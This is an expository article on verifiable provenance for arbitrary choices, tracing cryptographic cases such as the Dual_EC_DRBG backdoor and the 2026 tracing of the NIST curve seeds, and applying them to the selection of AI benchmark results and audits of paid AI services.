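# Verifiable provenance for arbitrary choices in AI evaluations and standards

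## Arbitrary choices and how outsiders can check them

Anyone who writes a technical standard or a test has to make arbitrary choices, which are choices among several defensible options that the stated purpose does not settle. For example, many different constants would work in a cipher, and more than one set of questions would make a fair exam. The provenance of an arbitrary choice is a record, which outsiders can check, of who made it, how and when. Cryptographers have argued about provenance since the 1970s because a constant can hide a backdoor (a weakness that only someone with secret knowledge can use), and a rigged constant looks the same as one chosen honestly. People who test AI systems also make arbitrary choices, and readers of their results usually can't check how those choices were made.

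One such constant is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90. It is the seed of P-256, an elliptic curve that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put into its digital signature standard in 2000. A fixed calculation turns the seed into b in the curve's equation, y² = x³ − 3x + b, and software uses points on the curve to sign messages and agree on secret keys. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seed without explanation. For 26 years, anyone could repeat the calculation, but that didn't show where the seed came from, and no one had another way to show it.

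If a company announces that its new language model scores 73% on a benchmark, a set of questions with a marking scheme, that score depends on several choices the reader doesn't see. Someone picked the questions. Someone wrote the harness, the code and settings that put the questions to the model and score its answers, and so decided how to word the prompt, how many attempts to allow and how to mark a half-right answer. Someone also set the random seed, the starting value that determines all the output of a pseudorandom number generator and so helps determine which words the model produces.

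Suppose also that 73% is too high because fair repetitions of the test would average 70%. The press release would read the same under any of three explanations. The company may have run the test many times and deliberately published the best run, which is manipulation. An engineer may have looked for bugs in the harness whenever a score was disappointing and stopped when one was good, without noticing the asymmetry, which is unconscious picking. Or the company may have run the test once, correctly, and got lucky, in which case the extra three points are noise.

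*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for paid AI services, where a customer cannot see whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper model. Simply rerunning a request can't settle this, because graphics processors calculate with limited precision and small variations, and a tiny difference can change one word and, with it, everything after. The audit instead forces an idealised full-precision run to follow the sequence of words that the provider's run produced, and compares the numerical scores that the two runs assign to each possible next word. Rounding errors alone produce a stable spread of differences. A substituted model shifts the differences systematically, and cruder arithmetic widens the spread. Measuring these differences over many requests lets an auditor distinguish honest noise from deviation.

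This requires a reference run and the provider's cooperation. It would not distinguish manipulation from unconscious picking, because the two differ in intent, which the figures don't show. Remedies therefore have to work regardless of motive.

### The arithmetic of private tries

Manipulation and unconscious picking both need more than one try. Let e be the fraction of options with some property that the chooser wants, and N the number of options that the chooser can try in private. A single option drawn at random lacks the property with probability 1 − e. If the draws are independent, all N of them lack it with probability (1 − e)^N. The chance that at least one has it is therefore

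1 − (1 − e)^N.

Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, use this formula for a designer who picks a curve from a pool of N and knows of a weakness that the public does not. Take e = 1/1,000. One try succeeds 0.1% of the time, 100 tries succeed 9.5% of the time, 1,000 tries about 63% and 3,000 tries 95%. (The tempting shortcut, N times e, works only while the product is small. At 1,000 tries it would promise certainty, when in fact the chooser comes away empty-handed 37% of the time.)

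*Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024) recounts an early version of the worry about P-256. In 1999, the cryptographer Michael Scott asked his readers to suppose that one curve in a million had a flaw known only to the NSA. The agency could generate random seeds, about a million of them, until one produced a flawed curve, and then publish that seed.

Cryptographers usually express N in bits, where b bits of freedom means 2^b possible tries. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic traced the NIST seeds to an ordinary pseudorandom number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, calculated that a designer free to claim any second of 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, would have had "barely 30 bits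 of freedom". Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 16 times that is about a billion. Whether a billion tries is enough depends on e. It is ample for finding Scott's one-in-a-million flaw, but far too few for finding a flaw that affects one curve in 2^100.

For test scores, e is large, so getting a flattering score takes far fewer tries than rigging a curve, which might take a million. Suppose the model's true rate is 70% and each test consists of 500 questions drawn at random from a big pool. Luck moves the score by about two points either way, so roughly one draw in six scores 72% or better. A company that makes ten such draws in private has an 84% chance of seeing at least one score that high, and its best score will average about 73%.

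Redrawing, which the technical literature calls grinding, means repeating a random or arbitrary choice in private and keeping the result that suits. Hidden selection means publishing the best of several private attempts without saying how many there were. The 27 private variants that Meta tried on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4 raised this issue. The formula assumes independent tries, so it needs some care in such cases. Ten near-identical versions of a model tested on the same questions tend to do well or badly together, so they count as fewer than ten independent tries.

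Checkers can use the same arithmetic. Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats on one request in ten and a check that catches only 1% of the cheated answers but never flags an honest one. Each randomly chosen request then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching it. The number of audits needed stays the same even if the service handles billions of requests a day. The method works only if the provider cannot tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

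### Tools for fixing, dating and limiting choices

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from it, or find other data with the same fingerprint. If a laboratory publishes the hash of its question file in January and the file itself in June, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed. The match doesn't show how the laboratory chose the questions. The committee behind ANSI X9.62, the standard that contains the recipe for P-256, confused a matching hash with evidence of how a choice was made when it called its curves "verifiably at random". Any of Scott's million seeds would have passed its check, which, as Bernstein and Lange point out, establishes only that a curve's coefficients came out of a hash function.

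A bare hash also reveals any value that is easy to guess. Suppose the laboratory wants to fix its pass mark now and keep it secret until the test is over. If the mark is a whole number from 0 to 100, an outsider can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. A salted commitment prevents this. The laboratory joins the message m (here, the pass mark) to a long random value r, the salt, and publishes c = Hash(m‖r). Later it reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is binding, because the laboratory cannot switch to another m, and hiding, because c alone reveals nothing about m. It proves that the laboratory had settled on m by the time c was published, but not how many values it tried first. The laboratory could also publish a separate commitment for every plausible pass mark and open only the convenient one, so outsiders need a full list of its commitments.

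A commitment is of little use without a date that the committing party cannot alter. To get a trusted timestamp, the author can have a disinterested third party sign the hash together with the time, or print the hash somewhere nobody can rewrite it, such as a newspaper. Either method proves that the data existed by that date, though the data may be years older. A date contained in the data itself is much weaker evidence. According to Valsorda's reconstruction, the generator behind the P-256 seed started from a clock reading of 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 UTC. Anyone can type in a clock reading, and no third party vouched for this one, so he allowed for the possibility that any second in a two-year span had been chosen.

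A nothing-up-my-sleeve number is a constant from an innocent public source, named after the magician's gesture of showing an empty sleeve. The designer of the Blowfish cipher filled its starting tables with the digits of pi, and Scott wanted the NSA to do the same for its curves. Such a number shows that nobody made up the digits to suit a purpose, but the designer could still have tried many sources and picked the one that suited. Digits taken from the ten-millionth place of pi would not be reassuring, because the designer might have searched for that place. Choosing pi over e, or one hash function over another, raises the same doubt to a lesser degree. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) therefore treats how much computation an attacker needs to produce a suitable bad curve as dependent on what the public will accept.

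A selection procedure is rigid if it leaves its author few or no free choices. The cryptography company Certicom sets public puzzles in which solvers get two points on a curve, P and Q, and must find how many copies of P add up to Q. If Certicom could pick Q freely, it could choose the number first and calculate Q from it, so it derives both points by a fixed rule. A secret relation between two published points is also the backdoor at issue in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised. Readers can check that a rigid procedure left few options, but they still have to ask who wrote the rule and whether that person wrote several and kept the one whose output they preferred. Bernstein and Lange failed the NIST curves on rigidity because the curves had a "large unexplained input", though they made that judgement before anyone had traced the seeds.

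When a choice can be made at random, it can be based on a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable values on a schedule and lets anyone check them afterwards. NIST runs one. An examiner might announce on Monday that Friday's noon value will select 100 questions from a numbered pool of 5,000, using a stated formula. On Friday anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the selection, and the examiner gets only one draw. Anything calculated from Friday's value must also have been made after that value was issued, and a trusted timestamp can show the latest time it could have been made. The guarantee of a single draw fails if the examiner made several announcements on Monday, or uses a supposed technical fault to justify a second draw after seeing the first. It also does not cover the pool, which someone may have filled with easy questions. And the public has to trust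 the beacon's operator. Public data from other sources may be no safer. In 2016 Bernstein and Lange warned NIST how embarrassing it would be to generate curves from Bitcoin data and then learn that an attacker could have afforded to manipulate that data.

Preregistration extends advance commitment to a whole study. The testers record their plan, measures and pass mark before they know the results. For example, they might record that the model passes if it solves at least 60 of 100 specified tasks, with one attempt at each and a specified prompt. If the record has a trusted timestamp, it proves that the plan came before the announced results, and readers can compare the report with the plan line by line. However, readers cannot tell whether the testers first ran a private pilot, saw the model solve 63 tasks, and then set the pass mark at 60. Testers can also register a study, quietly drop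 it and try again, which stays hidden unless the register is public and someone reads it.

### Choices that may be random and choices that need reasons

The only reason to prefer random seed 17 to random seed 18 is that it produces a result someone likes better. The same goes for which 100 questions to draw from a pool of similar ones. The remedy in these cases is to use a randomness beacon or a rigid rule, so that nobody with a stake in the result makes the choice.

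Unlike arbitrary choices, pass marks need reasons, and so do decisions about what to test and which errors count as dangerous. A tester who used a randomness beacon to decide between pass marks of 40% and 90% would prove that the choice was unbiased, but the pass mark would be useless. Outsiders can fairly ask for an argument, published before the results, that names the alternatives the author considered. It helps a great deal if the author later shows what the result would have been under those alternatives.

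Cryptographers have sometimes confused the two kinds of choice. Bernstein and Lange call it a myth that public parameters lose security unless they are as random as possible. Secret keys need randomness, but elliptic-curve cryptography depends on unusual curves whose number of points has a very large prime factor, and a curve picked uniformly at random is much less secure. They think the only way to tell whether randomness helps is to study the attacks on the particular system. The Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher from 1975, is an older example. Critics suspected a backdoor in its unexplained tables of constants, but the designers had selected the constants to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was then secret. Random tables would have been easier to defend in public but less resistant to the attack. The designers' reason did nothing to reassure the public while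 they kept it secret.

Many decisions have a part that can be justified and a part that is arbitrary. NIST justified the shape of its primes by the speed of the arithmetic, and the number of points had to meet conditions that ruled out known attacks, which left the seed as the arbitrary choice. An examiner can have reasons for how much organic chemistry to include in a chemistry exam, then pick the organic questions at random. Reasons may narrow a pass mark to between 60% and 70%, but the choice within that range is arbitrary, and about the best an author can do is fix the figure before the results arrive.

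### Constants and tests compared

The comparison between cryptographic constants and AI tests is a proposal, and the ten cases that follow are a way of examining it. There are two obvious reasons to doubt it. Running the P-256 seed through the recipe always gives exactly P-256, but repeating an AI test gives a slightly different score, so the check has to be statistical. Publishing a constant's full derivation can also settle a dispute about it without making the constant less useful, whereas a published test question may become worthless because developers can train a model on it.

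Some of the tools already work on claims about AI. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) covers developers' claims to have trained a model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about any one person in its training data. In the paper's protocol, the developer commits to the training data and then proves, without disclosing the data, that the training met the conditions for the guarantee. With a trusted source of public randomness, the exchange leaves a transcript that anyone can inspect. For a simple classifier on a dataset about the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, against roughly 100 hours for the previous approach, although the timed version does not itself offer the public transcript. This kind of proof relies on the exact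 definition of differential privacy, and no comparable definition exists for a fair sample of a model's abilities or for a sensible pass mark.

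## Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with unexplained constants

Dual_EC_DRBG is a pseudorandom number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 and withdrew in 2014. It relies on two constants, the elliptic curve points P and Q. The NSA supplied both and never explained publicly where Q came from. Whoever produced the points could have kept a secret number that makes the generator's output predictable, and nobody can tell from the points whether that happened. Several people recognised the danger before the standard came out. NIST printed a method for making points that are free of suspicion, but advised readers to use the NSA's points.

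### How the generator works

Cryptographic software needs random numbers for secret keys and for nonces, which are numbers that two computers use once and send each other openly when they set up a connection. A computer can collect only a little physical randomness, so it uses a pseudorandom number generator to stretch that into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state and replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later output. Since the same generator often supplies both public nonces and secret keys, its output must not reveal the state.

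In Dual_EC_DRBG the state is a number s, 256 bits long in the version that uses the curve P-256. A fixed rule combines any two points on the curve into a third, which mathematicians call adding them, and sP stands for s copies of P added together. One step has two parts, which the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey set out in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a slide presentation of December 2013:

output = the x-coordinate of sQ, with some bits removed

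next state = the x-coordinate of sP

Computing sP from s is quick, but recovering s from sP requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which has no publicly known practical solution on a curve of this size. Someone who sees the output therefore cannot work back to s.

However, someone who knows how P and Q are related doesn't need s. Suppose that P = dQ, and that an eavesdropper knows d. Then

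d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The eavesdropper multiplies the point that produced the output by d to get the point that determines the next state. One public nonce can therefore expose the secret keys the generator produces afterwards.

The eavesdropper sees only part of the x-coordinate of sQ and must guess the removed bits. The P-256 version removes just 16 of the 256 bits, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Removing half the bits would leave about 2^128, far too many to search. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, note that a generator releasing far fewer bits per step would have had no usable backdoor. It would also have avoided a slight bias in the output, which arises because the x-coordinates of curve points are not spread quite evenly over all 256-bit numbers and the generator releases nearly all of their bits.

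For any two points P and Q on this curve, some number d links them. A dishonest designer can therefore pick d first and calculate one point from the other, which takes only one try, unlike with Scott's one-in-a-million flaw. An honest Q and a rigged one can be the same point. They differ only in whether somebody knows d, which depends entirely on how that person produced Q.

### From the first drafts to withdrawal

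Around 1998, the X9 committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which writes standards for the financial industry, began work on random number generation. NIST had reason to join because it had approved only a few generators, and those had known design weaknesses, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST and NSA staff came to do most of the X9 work, and the NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG.

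Dual_EC_DRBG entered an international standard before NIST adopted it. By 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft on random numbers that 19 of the 24 voting countries approved. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It offered a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft, which already contained Dual_EC_DRBG with the P and Q that NIST later adopted. The standard ISO published in 2005 included the generator. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, call this route clever because it avoided academic cryptographers. ANSI charges so much for membership that few universities join, and ISO admits only national standards bodies.

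Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual_EC_DRBG at a NIST workshop in July 2004. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, which he justified by its "increased assurance". In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the X9 group that whoever made the constants P and Q might be able to predict the output. Two members of the group, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, had already worked this out by that January.

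NIST published its own draft, Special Publication 800-90, on 16 December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper on the bias, which he thought unacceptable in a generator of this type. Two researchers based in the Netherlands strengthened his attack in May and concluded that there was no reason to use the generator. NIST issued the standard in June, keeping Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators without correcting the bias.

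The danger became widely known in August 2007, when Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at the Crypto conference on the "possibility of a back door". They did not accuse anyone of using it. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. More than 50 officially validated products or components still came to include it, although academic cryptographers had assumed the warnings would end its use. It was also the default in BSAFE, a library from RSA Security that other companies built into their software.

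On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The Times also reported that the agency privately called its effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST told users to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE. NIST removed the generator from the standard in April 2014.

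Products already on the market still contained the generator. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed a security breach in the operating system of its NetScreen products, which used the generator, apparently at the US Defense Department's request. Kostyuk and Landau cite a later Bloomberg report that a group linked to the Chinese government had changed the generator's constants in 2012, which let somebody other than the NSA decrypt customers' traffic. The attackers could replace one unexplained constant with another instead of discovering the NSA's d, and the generator's output would still look just as random.

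### What happened when people asked about Q

Kelsey, who was helping to write both the X9 and the NIST documents, is the first person known to have asked where Q came from. He emailed Johnson on 27 October 2004, and Johnson answered within half an hour that P was the standard base point of the curve and Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". Making a public key this way starts with the private key, so whoever made Q had held the secret number, at least briefly. Johnson added that one could instead generate Q the way one generates a standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

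When the X9 group took up the question in 2005, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to qualify for official validation, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey's slides record the group's reaction as "Didn't seem like a real threat". According to the slides, the obvious remedy was to generate new points in a verifiably random way and make those the standard, but the group decided against this because at least one vendor had already built a product with the originals. It settled for an appendix on how users could generate their own.

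In the appendix's method, the user picks a string of data, hashes it, treats the hash as the x-coordinate of Q and publishes the string so that anyone can repeat the calculation. A derivation like this left room for doubt about the NIST curves, but it works much better for Q. A designer who tries a million strings gets a million points but doesn't know d for any of them, because finding even one d would require solving a discrete logarithm problem. Brown and Vanstone described the same remedy in a January 2005 patent application and added that P must also be verifiable or already fixed. Otherwise, the designer could derive Q honestly and then calculate a matching P.

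NIST included the method in its standard but gave users good reasons not to use it. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* documents that NIST told readers in the appendix to use the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". Another passage allowed only the supplied points in products that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's validation scheme for cryptographic products. The standard did not mention that whoever made P and Q might be able to predict the output. A vendor who made fresh points to guard against this would have lost official validation of the generator. In December 2013, Kelsey knew of nobody who had made their own points.

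In 2014, NIST asked seven outside experts to examine this history. Their individual reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), which advises NIST. One of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, noticed that users who generated their own points had to show that they had done so at random, but NIST never asked the NSA to do the same for the default points. He thought NIST could easily have held a public ceremony to generate new points by the method in its own appendix.

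The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, another of the experts, dismissed the argument about existing products. Two computers can communicate while using different random number generators, so NIST could have introduced new points without breaking any existing product or cancelling its certificate. It could also have validated the NSA's points for the agency's own devices while recommending new ones to everyone else.

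NIST was in the best position to insist, since it had the legal authority to leave the generator out of its standard, but it lacked the confidence to overrule the NSA on the mathematics. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had four cryptographers when it approved the generator, and Felten found that none was an expert on elliptic curves. In an internal draft on number-theoretic generators, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked Johnson or "one of the NSA guys" to check the text.

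Certicom had the expertise and was seeking patents both on using the backdoor and on avoiding it. The patent application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard, but few people noticed. Brown later said he had tried to make the possibility of a backdoor known "at first quietly", and had expected publicity to make NIST and X9 withdraw the default points.

After Schneier's article, NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and it kept the generator. Preneel called this answer evasive and thought NIST should have investigated who generated P and Q and told the public. NIST staff had known since 2004 that the NSA didn't want the subject discussed. Felten reports that, according to a NIST employee, NIST had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have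 one.

By 2007, an honest explanation from the NSA might not have helped. If its staff had made Q from a random private key and then destroyed the key, they could have said so but couldn't have proved it. As Schneier wrote, neither NIST nor anyone else could show that whoever made the constants lacked the key. Somebody has to create evidence of a constant's origin when the constant is made. Without that evidence, the only convincing remedy is to replace the constant.

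### Sabotage or blunder

Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had put a backdoor in the generator, but thought that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Besides the leaked memos, much of the evidence concerns the NSA's behaviour. It stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q. It opposed a bias correction that would also have made the backdoor impractical. Reuters reported that the NSA paid to make a slow generator the default in a popular library. The Snowden documents also describe a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards.

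A change to the standard in March 2007 is harder to interpret. In the 2006 version, the backdoor often failed if the software mixed in extra data whenever it requested random numbers. The revision added a calculation that made the backdoor usable again. NIST said the change was meant to protect earlier output if somebody stole the generator's current state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* argues that a simpler and faster design would have given better protection. It suggests that the NSA may have asked for the change after noticing the problem, but also says that the purpose is unclear.

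The generator seemed a poor choice for a deliberate backdoor, which suggests that the NSA may have blundered. In 2007 Schneier could not understand why the NSA wanted it so much, because the weakness was public and "rather obvious", and the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He recalled that the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and asked NIST to include it, expecting that nobody else would adopt something so ugly and slow. He also remembered telling NIST that other users could choose their own parameters. On this account, the NSA was looking after its own equipment and gave little thought to how its secrecy would look. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the 2014 experts, saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency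 to undermine the algorithm, though he found many faults in the process. As late as 2024, the security engineer Justin Schuh and Green debated whether the NSA had committed sabotage or a blunder.

George's account explains some of the record. The rule that denied validation to other points was already in the X9 draft of June 2004, before anyone added the appendix on making them, and the failure to revise the rule afterwards could have been an oversight. But if the NSA expected no one else to use the generator, it is hard to see why it would pay RSA Security to make it the default. Wanting the original points for its own devices also doesn't explain why the agency would forbid discussion of better ones for everybody else. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either matter.

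George also said that he had challenged critics to put in their own parameters and show that the attack worked in real life, and that nobody had done so. But Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers had posted such a demonstration a month before his talk. They replaced the points in several widely used libraries with points whose d they knew, and the backdoor worked in every case they analysed where the software actually used the generator. They had to use their own points because the NSA's d, if the agency kept it, has never become public. Their experiment therefore shows that the design was dangerous in practice, but not what the NSA knew.

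On the published evidence, it is much more likely than not that the NSA sabotaged the standard. If it did not, its own secrecy has left it unable to show that. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not decide whether it was also complicit, because he had not seen the original documents and NIST's records of its decisions were incomplete. NIST has since released emails, meeting notes and presentations on the standard under freedom of information requests, which are listed in NIST (2016).

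### NIST's reforms and its standing

*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives NIST's own account of what went wrong. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. A small, close-knit editing committee had ignored or played down outside criticism. One committee member championed the generator and wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Record-keeping was so informal that NIST later struggled to find old drafts, minutes and internal analyses. The published standard named only NIST staff as authors, although the NSA co-wrote it.

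VCAT, summing up the experts' 2014 reports, urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where it could, and become able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST could not simply stop asking for that advice, because a 2002 law directs it to consult the NSA and other agencies. The recommendation most relevant to provenance was Lipner's, that NIST's standards should contain no constants "whose origin and effectiveness cannot be explained". Felten wanted designs that resist backdoors no matter who picks the constants. For example, this generator could have passed its output through a one-way function to hide the point that the eavesdropper needs. Where a backdoor remains possible, he thought the standard should include a warning and explain how to reduce the risk.

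NIST set out its new procedures in NIST IR 7977, Regenscheid's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016). NIST asked for public comments on drafts in February 2014 and January 2015, and reports that the final version, of March 2016, incorporates VCAT's recommendations. Its principles include transparency, openness, technical merit and global acceptability. Kostyuk and Landau regard two changes as critical to NIST's independence from the NSA. NIST now accepts contributions to a proposed standard only in writing, and it acknowledges any agency that helps develop one, even if it may not name the individuals. By 2019 NIST had also more than tripled its number of cryptographers.

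Under these rules a reader could have learned in 2006 that Dual_EC_DRBG came from the NSA, which would have been a useful warning. But the rules only record who proposed something, and a signed proposal can still contain an unexplained Q. Kelsey doubted in 2015 that the procedural changes then under way would prevent another such case, writing, "Mostly they're not enough." He put more hope in independent expertise, a different culture at NIST and a recognition that well-funded attackers target standards.

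NIST nevertheless remained the world's main source of cryptographic standards. Kostyuk and Landau attribute this partly to trust it had earned earlier. Between 1997 and 2001 it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now one of the most widely used ciphers, through an open international competition. Researchers published attacks on one another's entries, and a Belgian design won. After 2013 many cryptographers were willing to believe that NIST had been deceived, and they saw it respond quickly and accept outside criticism. They later took part in its work on ciphers for small devices and on standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

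NIST also kept its role because nobody else could credibly replace it, as Kostyuk and Landau found when they examined European and non-governmental efforts. The European Union's best-known project of this kind, NESSIE, ran open evaluations much like NIST's, but it was a three-year research programme and nobody intended it to replace NIST. Continued reliance on NIST therefore did not purely reflect confidence in its reforms. Kostyuk and Landau also question how long this reliance will last, given the changing role of the United States in Europe and the increasing fragmentation of the internet.

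## The seeds of the NIST elliptic curves and how they were traced in 2026

After the Snowden documents exposed Dual_EC_DRBG, people began to suspect other constants the NSA had supplied, especially the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves. The NSA mathematician who supplied the seeds misremembered where they came from, and their origin stayed unknown until the Anthropic team traced them to a computer's clock. The discovery rules out most ways of rigging the curves, but it cannot show how many clock readings somebody tried before settling on these seeds.

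### From seed to curve

In 1997 the public learned of a very fast attack on elliptic curves whose number of points equals p, the prime number used in the curve's arithmetic. Such curves are rare and easy to avoid, but the ANSI committee writing the X9.62 standard wondered what other weak classes might be discovered. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, explain that the committee therefore decided to include some randomly generated curves, which were unlikely to belong to any special class. Choosing them required counting the points on each candidate curve, and the NSA's representative offered to supply suitable ones. Koblitz and Menezes call the counting a "formidable challenge" at the time. Bernstein and Lange consider it less difficult, citing a 1998 program that counted the points on 3,569 curves of nearly this size in 52 hours on a single PC.

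The P-256 seed is 160 bits long, and hashing it with the function SHA-1 gives another 160 bits. The curve needs 256, so the procedure adds 1 to the seed, hashes again and joins part of the first output to the second. The result, r, determines b in the curve's equation through the condition b²r ≡ −27 (mod p), meaning that b²r and −27 leave the same remainder when divided by p. The designer then counts the points on the curve and tries another seed if the count isn't prime. Koblitz and Menezes estimate that about one in 256 curves passes.

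The hash prevents a dishonest designer from starting with a weak curve and working back to a seed, but the designer could still try seeds until one produced a weak curve, as Scott feared.

### The forgotten joke

In September 2014 Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the curves, and asked where the seeds came from. Solinas answered that his team had hashed a humorous message but could not remember its exact wording or how they had hashed it. "Too bad," he wrote, because disclosing the details would have proved the team's innocence. In June 2015 he added that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He said that a colleague, Bob Reiter, had written the code and that nobody could find the archives. Bernstein and Lange, who later published the emails, hashed many variations on such phrases and eventually gave up.

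Solinas died in early 2023. By that October, the security engineer Steve Weis had published an article collecting what people knew of the story. Valsorda then published *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, which offered $12,288 for the inputs behind the five prime-field seeds, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. He addressed the offer to password crackers, who are used to guessing forgotten phrases from their hashes. He expected the phrase to include a counter, because most seeds fail the point count and Solinas would have had to try many. He also warned that some of the second-hand recollections might be wrong.

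People disagreed about what the phrase would prove. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that "nobody serious" would worry about the seeds once an intelligible English string turned up. Bernstein and Lange thought the phrase would be no evidence of innocence, because they counted far more than a billion plausible messages. Bob could be "Bob Reiter" or "Robert W. Reiter, Jr."; the raise could be a bonus, and could be big, giant or enormous; and the counter could come before or after the sentence, with or without leading zeros. A designer looking for a one-in-a-billion weakness could therefore have searched through sentences just as well as random numbers.

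### The generator and the clock

*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reported that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the passphrase theory. The model found the answer in under 30 minutes. Weis and Amir Omidi, who had helped fund the bounty, were on the team that claimed it on 15 October. They gave the prize to the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites.

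The procedure is very plain. A program reads the clock as a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and passes it to srand48, which starts a random number generator that comes with the C programming language. It draws one byte at a time and tries each run of 20 bytes as a seed. For P-256 the timestamp was 871696354, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the claim. Six clock readings account for all five NIST prime curves and for five further example curves in X9.62:

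| Clock reading (UTC) | Published curves, with candidate numbers | Valid candidates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | prime239v1 (2,185), prime239v2 (2,320), prime239v3 (3,048) | 5 |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192 (139), prime192v3 (5,228), prime192v2 (6,013) | 2 |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 (1,136) | 0 |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 (1,842) | 1 |
| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 (2,688) | 0 |
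| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 (7,026) | 3 |

Valsorda calls the function drand48, whereas Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises Anthropic's report as naming lrand48. The two functions share a hidden 48-bit number, X. Each call replaces X with the last 48 bits of 25,214,903,917·X + 11. Then drand48 returns the new X as a fraction between 0 and 1, while lrand48 returns its first 31 bits as a whole number. A program that keeps only the leading eight bits gets the same byte from either function.

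Anthropic also investigated the seeds of the NIST curves over binary fields, a separate group that is now little used. These seeds suggest that the generator was lrand48. The seed of one of these curves, B-233, is 74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3, and its five blocks are five consecutive outputs of lrand48. Each output leaves out the last 17 bits of X, and if those bits equal 39,203 at the first block, the formula produces the other four blocks exactly. A programmer could get the same numbers by multiplying drand48's fractions by 2^31, but lrand48 returns them directly.

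Chance cannot explain a match like the one for P-256. Two years of timestamps, with the first 8,000 or so candidates after each, give about 2^39 possible seeds, out of 2^160 strings of that length. The probability that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 1 in 2^121. So Solinas was mistaken about the joke being the source of these seeds. A standard from 2000 that reused the curves described them as the product of "repeatedly selecting a random seed" and counting points. Bernstein and Lange called that description unverifiable and incompatible with Solinas's story, but it turns out to have been roughly right.

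### What is still unexplained

The program also rejected any curve whose number of points had more binary digits than p, a rule that X9.62 does not contain. This looks like a convenience for programmers, since it lets both numbers fit in the same space. The rule cannot have affected the choice of P-256, because its p is about 2^224 below 2^256 and the number of points can differ from p by only about 2^129.

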